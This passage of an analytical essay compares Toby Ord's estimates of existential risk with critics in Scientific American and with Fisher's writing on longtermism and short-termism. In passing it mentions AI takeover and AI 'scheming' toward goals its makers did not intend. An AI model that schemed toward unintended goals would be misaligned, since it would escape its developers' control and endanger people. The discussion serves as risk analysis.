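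Part of this disagreement is about how to count indirect risk. Ord gives nuclear war only a 1 in 1,000 chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. But he also told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to the total risk because it makes other catastrophes more likely. That is at least ten times his figure for nuclear war. He agrees that war is more dangerous than his table suggests, though he still considers AI a much greater risk.

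The Scientific American article also dismisses the idea of an AI takeover because its author saw no evidence that machines would soon develop motives of their own. That argument looks weaker now, given the scheming that Ord described in 2025. A system doesn't need feelings or desires to work towards a goal that its makers didn't intend. The article's complaint that MacAskill neglects the harm people could do with AI is stronger, and Ord now includes armies of drones loyal to a single leader among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

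Fisher has some sympathy with critics of longtermism, and in his Vox essay he reports their complaint that it favours hypothetical people over living ones. This does not imply that he thinks longtermists exaggerate the danger of AI.

The claim about short-termism in the FUTURES Podcast summary is the closest Fisher comes to naming a greatest danger, and it doesn't conflict with Ord's ranking. Short-termism could not kill everyone by itself, but like a war between great powers, it could make several catastrophes more likely, including one caused by AI. Someone could consistently believe that unaligned AI is the most likely direct cause of an existential catastrophe and that short-term thinking is the main reason people would fail to prevent it.
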